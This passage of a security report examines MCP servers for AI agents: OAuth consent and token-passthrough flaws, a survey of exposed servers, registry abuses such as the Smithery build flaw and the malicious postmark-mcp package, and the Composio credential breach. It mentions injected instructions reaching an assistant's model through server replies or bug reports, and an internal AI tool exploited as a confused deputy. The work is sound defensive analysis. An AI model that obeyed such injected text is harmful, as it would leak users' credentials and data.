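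The remedy is to tie consent to the browser in which the user gave it. When the user approves a client, the proxy stores the `state` value and also places it in a cookie in that browser. When the upstream service sends a browser back, the proxy compares the returned value with the cookie and rejects the request if they differ or the cookie is missing. This stops the attack because the cookie is in the attacker's browser, while the code arrives from the victim's. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the proxy must not set the cookie before the user has approved, because anyone who opened the link would then receive it without approving anything. The value should work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

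An attacker might still get around this by planting his own cookie in the victim's browser. A website can often set cookies for other subdomains of the same domain, so control of one neglected subdomain might be enough. Obsidian Security demonstrated this against the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, but only by simulating a subdomain takeover on the researchers' own machine. Browsers bind cookies whose names start with `__Host-` to the exact address that set them, which prevents this attack. The guidance requires that prefix for consent cookies.

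Obsidian Security reported its findings to the companies in July and August 2025, and the maintainers added the detailed consent rules to their guidance that November. On March 31, 2026, GitHub published the advisory on FastMCP, a widely used library for building MCP servers. The library's proxy component asked for consent but did not check that the browser returning from the upstream service was the one in which the user had consented. GitHub rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10, and version 3.2.0 fixes it. The reporters confirmed the attack only with GitHub as the login service, but they concluded from the source code that it would work with any service that skips consent for known clients.

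Following these rules is a lot of work for an operator who only wanted to put some tools in front of an existing service. Obsidian Security expects more upstream services to build MCP support into their own systems, now that metadata documents mean they don't have to offer dynamic registration. That would remove the proxy, leaving one sign-in and one token. But when the company tested 78 authorization servers used with MCP, only three supported metadata documents.

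### Forwarding the assistant's own token

An operator could avoid the second sign-in by having the assistant obtain a token for the hosting service. The MCP server would accept that token and forward it to the service with each request. Developers call this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. An MCP server that calls an upstream service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

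One reason is that the shortcut removes the audience check. A server that accepts tokens meant for the hosting service cannot distinguish a token the assistant obtained for this purpose from one stolen elsewhere, so a thief can use the MCP server to extract data. The assistant also holds a token that works directly at the hosting service, so it can bypass any rate limit or monitoring on the MCP server. Obsidian Security found a case that combined several of these mistakes. An unnamed company's proxy did not ask for consent and gave each client a token containing the user's name and access key for the underlying service, so an attacker who obtained a token could use that service without going through the MCP server.

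Passthrough also makes it harder to trace requests through audit records. Suppose someone deletes a branch of the company's code through the proxy, and an investigator wants to know which program did it. With separate tokens, the hosting service's log shows that `repo-proxy` acted on the employee's account, and the proxy's log shows that `client-71` made the call at that moment. The investigator can identify the assistant by combining the two logs. With passthrough, the proxy may be unable to tell clients apart, because some tokens can be read only by their issuer. The hosting service's log may attribute the request to whichever client originally got the token, with no sign that an MCP server forwarded it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists both problems.

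Separate tokens help only if the proxy names the right audience in each one. GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same library. The assistant correctly named the target MCP server, but the proxy instead issued the token for a general base address from its settings. If an operator ran several servers with the same base address, a token for one could work at another.

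### The survey of remote servers

The survey that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 is the most detailed attempt to measure how often the problems described so far occur. The researchers searched for remote servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, using text typical of MCP. They found 28,715 different combinations of address and port. A script sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that replied as an MCP server should, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

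Of these servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a static token or API key. Anyone who finds the address of a server that requires no authentication can call its tools.

The researchers looked for flaws in the sign-in itself among the 2,428 servers with OAuth. Registering by hand with every server would have taken too long, so they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration. From these they removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that needed no authentication. Another 573 could not be tested, 316 of them because of strict company access controls. They also excluded seven that returned a result without any user interaction, which left 119 servers.

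The researchers connected to each of the 119 servers with the Copilot assistant in Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a security-testing program that can inspect and alter web requests. An add-on they wrote used the redirect address to tell the two sign-ins apart. It assigned messages to the sign-in between the assistant and the MCP server if the address was on the user's computer, and to the sign-in between the MCP server and the upstream service if it was on a remote server. The add-on then used the `state` values and codes to match each request with its reply and with the later exchange for a token.

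Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic, such as a missing `state` value. To find others, the add-on changed part of a request, such as the redirect address, and checked whether the server still accepted it. One flaw concerned what the user sees on the consent page, so a person had to inspect the page. The researchers checked all 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325 of them. Most of the 54 false alarms arose because the add-on followed only the first five redirects in a chain and missed checks that came later.

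The flaws fall into nine types in four groups. The first three groups come from how MCP services use OAuth, and the fourth contains mistakes common across the web.

| Group (servers affected, of 119) | Flaw | What the server does wrong | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration (115) | Malicious registration | Lets an anonymous client register any redirect address | 114 |
| | Blind client trust | Accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | 12 |
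| Delegated authorization (18) | Layer inconsistency | Requires PKCE from the assistant but leaves it out upstream | 12 |
| | Nested context pollution | Puts the return address in the upstream `state` value without protecting it | 7 |
| Open client environment (102) | PKCE downgrade | Accepts a sign-in without PKCE or with its weaker form | 81 |
| | Consent page bypass | Does not show the user the redirect address | 72 |
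| Common OAuth mistakes (34) | Open redirect | Accepts a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 |
| | Weak state | Omits the `state` value or makes it predictable | 3 |
| | Code replay | Accepts the same code twice | 6 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more groups. The counts by type add up to 335, not the stated total of 325, so at least one figure in the paper must be slightly wrong. The researchers reported the serious cases to the operators and obtained nine CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

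Nested context pollution affects only servers with the double role. In the third step of the proxy sign-in, the proxy must keep track of where to send the user at the end. Some developers write that address into the `state` value that travels through the browser. An attacker can start a sign-in, replace the address with their own and send the altered link to a victim. If the proxy doesn't check the value when it comes back, it sends the victim's code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a server with tools for managing databases. Of the 81 servers with the double role, 40 put the address in the `state` value, and seven of these accepted an altered one. A proxy can avoid the problem by keeping the address in its own records and sending only a random label through the browser.

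### How far the results reach

The researchers found a flaw in all 119 servers, but they had selected those servers for supporting dynamic registration, which is itself the main source of flaws. At 114 of them, the flaw was that registration accepted any redirect address. The survey has no comparable figures for the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration. The researchers write in their discussion that all 1,118 OAuth servers offered dynamic registration, but they had picked those 1,118 for that reason. Of all the OAuth servers they found, 46% offered it. Excluding servers behind company access controls may also have skewed the sample, in a direction that can't be determined from the data.

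The flaws also differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. An attacker who registers his own redirect address still needs the victim to click on a link and, unless the service skips the consent page, to approve his client. Leaving out PKCE does harm only if an attacker can obtain an authorization code. At one server with tools for editing documents, the researchers found both missing PKCE and an open redirect, which together were enough to take over an account. The paper doesn't report how many servers had flaws that combined into a complete attack. For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped before taking over any real account and confirmed the full attacks only in controlled settings.

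The survey gives no count of the proxies open to the silent consent attack. It does cover two of the conditions the attack needs. Of the 119 servers, 114 allowed unrestricted registration and 81 had the double role, so at least 76 must have had both. But the attack also needs an upstream service that remembers consent and a proxy that fails to ask for its own, and none of the nine types tests for that combination. The closest is a consent page that omits the redirect address, which was found at 72 servers. A user who is asked for consent on such a page has little chance of noticing the attacker.

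Even with those reservations, the finding on registration is worrying. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers accept only redirect addresses that fit an approved pattern. Obsidian Security saw some operators do this successfully by allowing addresses on the user's own computer, the special links that open desktop programs, and a list of approved websites. However, an assistant that runs on an unfamiliar website then cannot connect until the operator approves that website, an inconvenience that dynamic registration was supposed to remove. Requiring PKCE has no such drawback, because clients that follow the specification already use it.

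### How many servers are open to anyone

The share of servers without authentication, 40.55%, comes from a much larger sample than the flaw counts, but it doesn't measure how many servers expose sensitive data. Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of these servers, whose size they don't give, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One server, however, belonged to a company's customer management system and was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could search over 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

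The survey counts addresses, not organizations. The researchers found that more than a third of the servers with dynamic registration were duplicates, but they did not check the open servers for duplicates. The survey also omits servers on private networks, which the search engines can't reach.

Other counts measure different things. Goldberg's earlier *Exposing the Unseen* found 1,862 exposed servers, checked 119 by hand and could list the tools of all 119 without logging in. (These are not the 119 servers of the later survey.) Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, and over 21,000 by May 6. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, had started looking for MCP only on April 24, so much of the increase probably reflects better coverage. It read the lists of tools but never called a tool, so its totals show how many services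 responded to an unknown client, not how many had tools that client could have used.

An operator may let anyone see a server's list of tools but still refuse anonymous calls to them. The cloud security company Wiz tested both in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. It found that about 70% of exposed servers returned their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. Wiz does not give the number of servers, so the percentages are hard to weigh, but the drop from 70% to 42% suggests that counts of open tool lists considerably overstate the problem.

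*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a later count by an independent researcher, found that 91.8% of the 414 servers examined in July 2026 lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers that use API keys or fixed tokens. Padilla also left out any server that answered his first message with an authentication error, so many protected servers never entered the sample. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten servers were open, or that security had become worse since May. In one scan, Padilla recorded which servers let a caller use tools without a credential, and 106 of 464 (23%) did. Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared, so any of these counts describes only a particular week.

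None of them is a direct update of the May survey. It seems safe to conclude that thousands of MCP servers respond to clients that haven't signed in, that a substantial minority also perform tasks for those clients, and that, in the one sample anyone checked, most of the open servers held nothing of value.

The reasons servers are open are less certain. Wiz blames old software, because nearly all the servers it found settled on the November 2024 version of the protocol, which had no authorization framework. But Censys found 89% on the March 2025 version, which does have one. Client and server negotiate the version when they connect, so the results may differ because the two scanners requested different versions. Authorization is optional in every version, so a server on a newer version can also be open.

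The double role makes an open server more dangerous, because a server that holds its own upstream credential and requires none from callers will use that credential for anybody. Wiz found such a server in front of a company's internal issue tracker. A search through it returned 47 critical security issues, some with passwords or keys in the text. The tracker received valid requests with the server's usual credential, so there were no failed logins or anything else to trigger an alarm. The operator can prevent this by requiring a login for tool calls, and can reduce the damage by limiting what the server's credential can access.

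## Registries that list and host other people's servers: the Smithery flaw

An employee who picks an issue-tracker server from a public registry relies on the server's author and the registry's operator. If the registry also hosts the server, she relies on the security of the registry's machines too. The sign-in checks confirm which server her assistant has reached, but not what code runs there.

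### What a registry checks before it accepts a server

A registry can check the publisher's name, scan the code, and build and run the server itself. Few do all of this.

The official MCP Registry concentrates on verifying names. A server's name must match a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher controls, as in `io.github.alice/weather-server`. To prove control of a domain, a company puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website and signs with the matching private key. To publish under the name of a GitHub organization, a developer must be one of its owners. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organization's entries. The registry's moderation policy is, in its own words, "quite permissive", and the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam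 and completely broken servers.

A registry's "scan" may involve very little checking. When a developer submits a server to Smithery, the platform scans it to get the list of tools to display on the server's page, according to its publishing guide. At the other extreme, Docker builds some of the servers in its catalogue itself, signs the resulting containers, records what went into them and keeps checking them for known vulnerabilities.

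Most registries are fairly permissive. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that 9 of 11 registries accepted a malicious test server in 2026. A later study by the same company, covered in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers, some of them at expired domains. OX Security sells protection against such risks, but academic work has raised similar concerns. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. On one registry, mcp.so, 6.75% of links to server code were broken. They also warn that the sample configurations on mcp.so may contain the server owner's real credentials.

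### From a build setting to a stranger's API key

In June 2025, Smithery was building and running servers for anyone who submitted a GitHub repository. Each repository contained a settings file that gave the locations of the Dockerfile and the build context. The Dockerfile lists the instructions for building the container, and the build context is the folder whose files those instructions may copy. This folder should have been inside the developer's repository, but Smithery accepted any location on the build machine.

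Researchers at GitGuardian submitted a server that named the folder above its repository as the build context. A build fails if the context includes any file the build user cannot read, so they could not use the whole disk. The context also had to contain their Dockerfile. The folder above the repository met both conditions and turned out to be the build user's home directory. Their Dockerfile copied the directory and sent a list of its files to an outside address. With a second build, they retrieved a Docker settings file containing a token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used.

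The token was meant for Fly.io's store of container images. Fly.io uses the same type of token for the interface that controls running machines, and only a token's privileges determine which of the two it can access. Smithery's token worked for both. The researchers used it to list the 3,243 applications in Smithery's account, some of which were parts of Smithery's own systems. They also ran a harmless command on one machine and found that they had root access, meaning full control of it.

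They then installed an ordinary network-recording program on a hosted server and captured the requests from clients. One request contained a client's API key for Brave, a search company. According to Smithery's *Deployments*, the platform's hosting guide at the time, if a server needed settings from the user, such as an API key, Smithery put them in the web address of the request in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Sending the key in a header, as MCP requires for access tokens, would not have protected it, since someone recording traffic inside the server can read the headers too.

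If the employee had been using a hosted server for her issue tracker, an attacker could have captured her tracker key in the same way and used it to access the tracker directly, even if neither she nor the server's author had made a mistake. The attacker could also have changed the server's replies to insert instructions for her assistant's model.

GitGuardian discovered the path error on June 10, 2025, and reported the full attack to Smithery on June 13. Smithery replied the same day, deployed a partial fix and replaced the token on June 14, and completed the fix on June 15. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) gives the same dates for the report and the final fix. GitGuardian published its account on October 15 and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It did not say how long the flaw had existed or who had searched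 which logs, so an earlier attack remains possible. The token could access 3,243 applications, and GitGuardian showed that a key could be stolen on one server.

### The path error and the powerful token

The path error and the token's excess authority were separate faults, and each would probably have done much less harm without the other.

If Smithery had left the path unchecked but used a token that worked only for the image store, an attacker could still have read the build user's files and taken the token. The attacker could not have run commands on the hosted servers or recorded their traffic directly. But a build system normally has to upload images, so the token might have let the attacker replace another developer's image and wait for Smithery to run the replacement. GitGuardian does not discuss this possibility, which a token valid for a single image would have ruled out.

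If Smithery had checked the path but kept the powerful token, the researchers' builds would have failed without exposing it. But the token would still have been in a file on a machine that processed build instructions from strangers, and any other leak of that file would have put every hosted server at risk. Smithery replaced the token, which made the exposed copy useless. GitGuardian doesn't report whether the new token had fewer privileges.

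OAuth tokens would have reduced the damage for users because their lifetime and scope are limited, but an attacker who controls a server can capture them as easily as API keys. GitGuardian compares the case to a 2025 attack on the software company Salesloft, in which criminals exploited the way the company stored its customers' OAuth credentials. Any platform that handles many customers' credentials lets an attacker reach many of them through a single breach, as happened at Composio in May 2026.

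Smithery has since moved away from this kind of hosting. In January 2026, Smithery (2026) announced that it was rebuilding its hosting platform and that servers on its free plan would stay online only until March 1. Under its current guide, developers find their own hosting and give Smithery the address. This means Smithery doesn't have to build a stranger's code, but its gateway still forwards requests to the server.

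### Names that look right

A user searching a registry for a well-known service may find several servers with its name. The security company UpGuard (2026) searched unverified servers for 43 brand names taken from verified ones. For every official server, it found 3 to 15 unverified servers using the same brand name. These unverified servers made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied. Nine remote servers carried the name of HubSpot, a marketing software company. All nine were receiving traffic, but only one came from HubSpot.

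Most of these servers may well be honest, since a developer who writes a HubSpot tool has to mention HubSpot somewhere, but users have little help in telling them from dishonest ones. In UpGuard's sample of 847 servers at Smithery, only 8% had the badge for official vendors. GitHub's registry, which lists only official servers, had 57 entries, compared with more than 17,000 on mcp.so.

UpGuard also examined 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found misspelled and oddly capitalized server names. It takes these as evidence that users make the errors that lookalike names rely on. This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the configuration files that Li and Gao describe, the user's name for a server is only a label. The command or web address next to it determines which server starts, so a misspelled label can appear beside the correct address.

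Verifying a name confirms that a publisher controls an account, but it may reveal little about who the publisher is. At the time of UpGuard's research, the most used GitHub server on Smithery came from the repository of an individual called "GigaChatTester". Anyone who broke into that account could have changed code that thousands of developers relied on. Li and Gao found 304 servers that an attacker could take over without breaking into anything. Their owners had changed their GitHub account names, and GitHub was redirecting visitors from the old addresses. If an attacker registered an abandoned name and created a repository with the same title, everyone who followed the registry's old link would reach the attacker's repository instead.

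Attackers can also fake a reputation. A second report by UpGuard (2026), published in May, describes how a criminal group called SmartLoader copied a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. Over three months, the group created five fake GitHub accounts that copied one another's projects to look like a community of developers. It then got its version listed in a registry. The copy stole saved passwords, session cookies and access keys from users' computers. A name check would not have stopped this, because the group controlled its accounts. One clue was that the original author was not among the contributors.

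Campaigns of this kind continue. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) describes servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launch malware on Windows computers as soon as they start. Asking the user to confirm every tool call doesn't prevent this, because the malware runs before the agent makes its first call.

### An update that copied every email

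Postmark, an email delivery service, keeps an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer with no evident connection to the company copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on the package registry npm, where it passed for an official product. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found nothing wrong with the first 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that blind-copied him on every email the server sent.

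Suppose the employee's assistant had been using this package to send mail. When she asked it to write to a colleague, the assistant would have called the right tool with the right arguments, using a valid credential that allowed sending. The publisher's code would then have added another recipient. The extra address would not have appeared on the confirmation screen or in the model's input unless the server reported it.

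The developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) also gives September 17 as the date for version 1.0.16. Koi describes a betrayal of trust built up over months, but these dates suggest it happened much faster. Fifteen clean versions in two days don't show a long record of good behaviour, and a registry that displayed the package's age could have warned users that it was new.

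The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% led to active use and treats each user as an organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

```
1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organizations
300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day
```

Koi itself calls this a guess. PolicyLayer's *Typosquatting MCP Servers* reports 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared, which is consistent with it being available only briefly. Automated systems also fetch new packages, so the download count doesn't measure the number of users. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed would have kept sending him emails.

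A check at admission would have examined a harmless version of the program. Users can protect themselves from a bad update by pinning, which means fixing the version they install. Many unknowingly run the latest version instead. According to Li and Gao, `npx`, a common command for starting local servers, automatically fetches it from npm. Even when a server is pinned, it usually depends on other packages whose versions may still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers silently downloaded new dependencies. To prevent this, a developer has to pin those packages too, or run a container image identified by a hash of its contents.

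According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the details of a published version in the official registry cannot be changed. This does not stop the operator of a remote server from changing its code or the tool descriptions that a user has already approved.

### What scanners agree on

Automated scanning seems the obvious remedy for registries with too many entries to review by hand. The largest comparison of scanners uses skills from ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw. A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with programs attached, so the results apply to MCP servers only by analogy. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues studied 67,453 skills that the registry had put through three scanners. The researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

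| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged among 206 skills the registry judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 | 7.75% | 150 |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.57% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and requested powers, partly with a language model | 32,856 | 48.71% | 14 |

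At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection. Koc and colleagues found that, for any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

That last figure exaggerates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap would have been only 13.5% (4,434 of 32,856). It actually flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They had only 586 in common, an overlap of 6.5%, so neither could replace the other. SkillSpector also flagged most of what each of them found, but 1,821 skills were flagged only by VirusTotal and 805 only by static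 analysis.

A flag also means different things in different scanners. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly uses the user's own login to copy their meeting notes to local files. The registry judged the skill clean. Both results are reasonable, because the skill has considerable access but uses it as described. SkillSpector flagged almost a third of the skills that the registry judged clean, so blocking everything it flags would remove thousands of these skills.

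The study cannot establish how often any scanner is wrong, because the registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues do not treat those verdicts as ground truth. The model also classified as malicious 50 skills that no scanner had flagged, based on other evidence such as the skills' origin. Without human review, it is unknown how many of those 50 were real threats or how many malicious skills were missed.

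In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro looked for exploitable mistakes in MCP servers rather than malicious code. They had an AI agent search about 19,000 server repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They checked those 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

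About four in five of the final agent's findings were false alarms or of little practical importance. In more than half of the 438 cases, the agent ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could change a database through a server that already let its users do so. But the confirmed flaws were serious. The most common let an attacker insert commands into database queries (26%) or run code on the server (22.5%). Another 19% were path errors, the same kind of mistake that Smithery made in its build system. These rates are specific to the models and instructions in that test, and newer models may do better.

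Oliveira and Fiser mistakenly estimate that around 770 of the 19,000 repositories are vulnerable. They divide 93 by 2,287, which gives 4.1%, and multiply by the number of repositories, but the 4.1% is a share of reported vulnerabilities. Applied to the 15,000 reports from which they drew the sample, it gives about 610 confirmed vulnerabilities, in fewer repositories if some contain several. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the last agent rejected or searched for flaws that the first agent missed.

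Either kind of scan could miss postmark-mcp, because adding a blind copy is normal for an email program and the malicious line contained no programming mistake. Koi says its system detected the change in behaviour between versions. This approach is promising for packages, because a small update is easier to examine than a whole program, but Koi gives no rate of false alarms. With a remote server, the registry may have no code to compare. Even if the operator publishes the source, the registry can't tell whether the same code is running at the address. Docker avoids this problem for the containers it builds itself, since its signature ties each one to a known build, but a signature on version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have been valid even with the malicious line included.

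## A platform that stores users' credentials: the Composio breach of May 2026

A credential broker such as Composio stores users' credentials, whereas Smithery's hosted servers received a user's key with each request. On May 21, 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had broken into its internal systems. The attacker had obtained credentials for about 5,000 connected accounts, nearly all of them on GitHub.

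### How a broker makes a call

Without a broker, developers often put an agent's keys in environment variables, which the agent's program can read. Composio's *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* describes this as the default in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents.

Suppose the employee's assistant instead reaches her mail, the code repository and the issue tracker through Composio. She has signed in to each service once, and Composio has stored the tokens. The assistant's developer has an API key for Composio itself. I'll call this a Composio key, because users also give Composio API keys from other services. When she asks for the latest code changes, the call goes through these steps, which follow O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, an article on Composio's blog:

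1. The developer's application opens a session for the employee's user ID. The assistant sends the name of a GitHub tool and its arguments. The request carries the Composio key but nothing that GitHub would accept.
2. Composio checks the key and finds the customer, project and user that the request belongs to. A project is a separate compartment for connected accounts.
3. It compares the call with the limits the customer's administrator has set, such as a ban on deleting anything, and renews the GitHub token if necessary.
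4. It starts a container for this one call, decrypts the token, adds it to the request and sends the request to GitHub.
5. It returns GitHub's answer to the assistant and discards the container.

The session determines whose token Composio uses, so text hidden in a bug report can't switch the assistant to a colleague's mailbox by changing the tool's arguments. But the user ID comes from the developer's application, and Composio's *Security overview* makes customers responsible for authenticating their own users. If an application let a visitor type in someone else's ID, Composio would attach that person's token, and all of its own checks would succeed.

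Composio doesn't have a tool for every function of every service. When a tool is missing, a developer can use a feature called Proxy Execute to write the web request and have Composio add the credential. Without a check on the destination, a caller could send the request to their own server and receive the token. According to Composio's *Changelog* (2026), the company began rejecting requests on April 24 if they went to a different domain from the one the account belongs to. A Gmail connection can still call other addresses under `googleapis.com`.

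### A test from the agent's side

The most detailed published test of this kind of design concerns a different product. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Corvic AI tested their own company's credential vault on September 27, 2026. Code that an agent runs on Corvic's platform is given only a list of connectors, such as one for GitHub. The platform adds the credential to a request after it has left the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs.

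The researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They looked for credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually keep them, and in the headers of their own outgoing requests. They also sent requests to three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and to an OpenAI address that requires a login. Finally, they tried the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can collect credentials. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

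All 16 probes across seven areas gave the expected result. GitHub recognized the account even though the code had no credential. The searches found nothing, the echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's server returned a missing-authentication error. The cloud addresses did not respond within six seconds.

The call to FRED failed because the connector was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues count this as a configuration fault with a safe outcome. The failure also weakens the experiment a little, since FRED's reply doesn't show that the vault had attached any credential. The GitHub experiment is better evidence that the vault sends a credential only where it belongs, because the connector demonstrably worked there and two echo services still received no credential.

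Sixteen probes can't show how often such a vault would fail. The researchers did not test redirects, the renewal of OAuth tokens or a hostile destination. They also tested only from the agent's side and did not verify how the vault encrypts tokens or isolates customers from one another. The Composio attacker got into the broker's internal systems, which this kind of test doesn't cover.

### Stealing a token and misusing a connection

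A thief who has the employee's GitHub token can use it from his own computer, bypassing the broker's limits and logs, until the token expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who controls only the assistant's instructions has to send every call through the broker, which logs it. He can use only the tools the session allows, though these may include sending mail, and he loses access when the session ends. Composio lets developers switch off individual tools, but they have to build for themselves any step in which a person approves a call (O'Leary).

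Kenney and colleagues roughly quantify this difference by rating each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. With a vault, the score for finding a credential in the agent's environment drops from 20 to 4. The score for injected instructions drops only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' judgements about their own product, but the order of the three reductions seems right, because a vault hides the token without changing what it permits.

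GitHub would reject a stolen Composio key, but an attacker who holds one can have Composio make calls on behalf of the users in that key's project. Cyera's *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI* reports dozens of API keys for Composio and similar platforms among credentials in publicly accessible files.

For a long time, anyone with a Composio key could also use it to obtain the tokens themselves. Composio's *Changelog* (2026) shows that its API returned full access and refresh tokens until April 22, when Composio began replacing them with "REDACTED". The change covered only accounts connected through Composio's own OAuth registrations. Customers who had registered their own application with a service could still retrieve raw tokens if they had turned masking off, and so could anyone who stole their Composio key. These rules still applied when the attack began four weeks later.

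### How the attacker got in

The main source for the breach is a bulletin by Composio (2026), which the company updated repeatedly between May 21 and May 27. It describes this sequence:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until he gained a foothold in an internal AI tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report connector failures.
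2. Through the tool, he obtained elevated access to the automated systems that repair faulty connectors.
3. He registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs tools for its customers.
4. By chaining these steps, he became able to run his own code in that environment.

The monitoring tool seems to have been a confused deputy. It had a legitimate reason to reach the repair systems, which was to get failing connectors fixed, and those systems could evidently influence what ran in the sandbox. If the tool had only been able to file reports for an engineer, the attacker could probably have done much less with the foothold. Composio does not say whether the attacker got in by prompt injection or through an ordinary software flaw.

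The bulletin also doesn't explain how the attacker got from running code in the sandbox to holding thousands of GitHub tokens. There are two possible explanations, but both are guesses. The attacker may have copied the tokens in the sandbox, since that is where the token is added to the request in the design O'Leary described in September. The attacker might also have used stolen Composio keys to retrieve the tokens of customers who had masking turned off.

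The bulletin includes a separate notice about magic links, which are emailed links that sign in whoever opens them. The attacker had compromised the Gmail tokens of some Composio employees and used magic links to enter auxiliary systems. Composio says this abuse happened in its staging system, a copy of a service used for testing, but doesn't say where it fits in the sequence above.

Later accounts disagree about the order of the steps in the attack. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) writes that it began with an employee's Gmail token, which the attacker used to read the employee's mail and open a sign-in link for the monitoring tool. Dhawani, in *What the Composio Breach Should Change About How We Run Agents*, emphasizes the tool sandbox and its access to outside addresses. Kapoor writes for a company that sells protection for OAuth connections, and Dhawani for a competitor of Composio,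 so each emphasizes the step that his company's products address.

Kapoor's order of events is plausible, and it would explain how an outsider reached an internal tool. But it goes beyond the bulletin he cites and doesn't explain how the attacker got the Gmail token. The reverse order is also possible. If employees had connected their own mailboxes to the staging system for testing, an attacker already inside could have found their tokens there. Composio has since published an incident update, with a timeline and the results of independent reviews, and an article on how it rebuilt its credential security.

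The start of the attack is also uncertain. In the bulletin, Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 21. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), a notice from an AI agent service that used Composio, gives a possible start of 06:00 UTC, about two hours before that period begins.

### What the attacker took

Composio lists 5,042 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and 29 to two dozen other services, including Jira, Slack and Notion. It identifies 19 of the 41 connections outside GitHub as its own test accounts. At least one of the GitHub tokens was also internal and gave access to Composio's production code.

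Composio puts the leaked connections at about 0.3% of all active connections. This allows an estimate of how many it was storing:

```
5,042 / 0.003 = about 1.7 million active connections
```

Since 0.3% is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.0 million. NHI Mgmt Group's *Customer held OAuth tokens turn platform credential stores into the threat model* reports the same estimate from the company Hush Security, which derived it from the same percentage, so it isn't independent support. Composio's *Packaged proof*, a marketing article, mentions more than a million connected accounts, which is consistent with the estimate. The estimate doesn't give the number of people, because one person may have connected several accounts.

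The attacker also likely had access to a cache, a store for quick retrieval, that contained 5,241 Composio keys. Kapoor adds these to the GitHub tokens to get "10,242 doors". This total is misleading because a GitHub token opens one account, whereas a Composio key may open all the accounts in a project or none. Kapoor also says that the attacker copied the keys, which Composio does not say.

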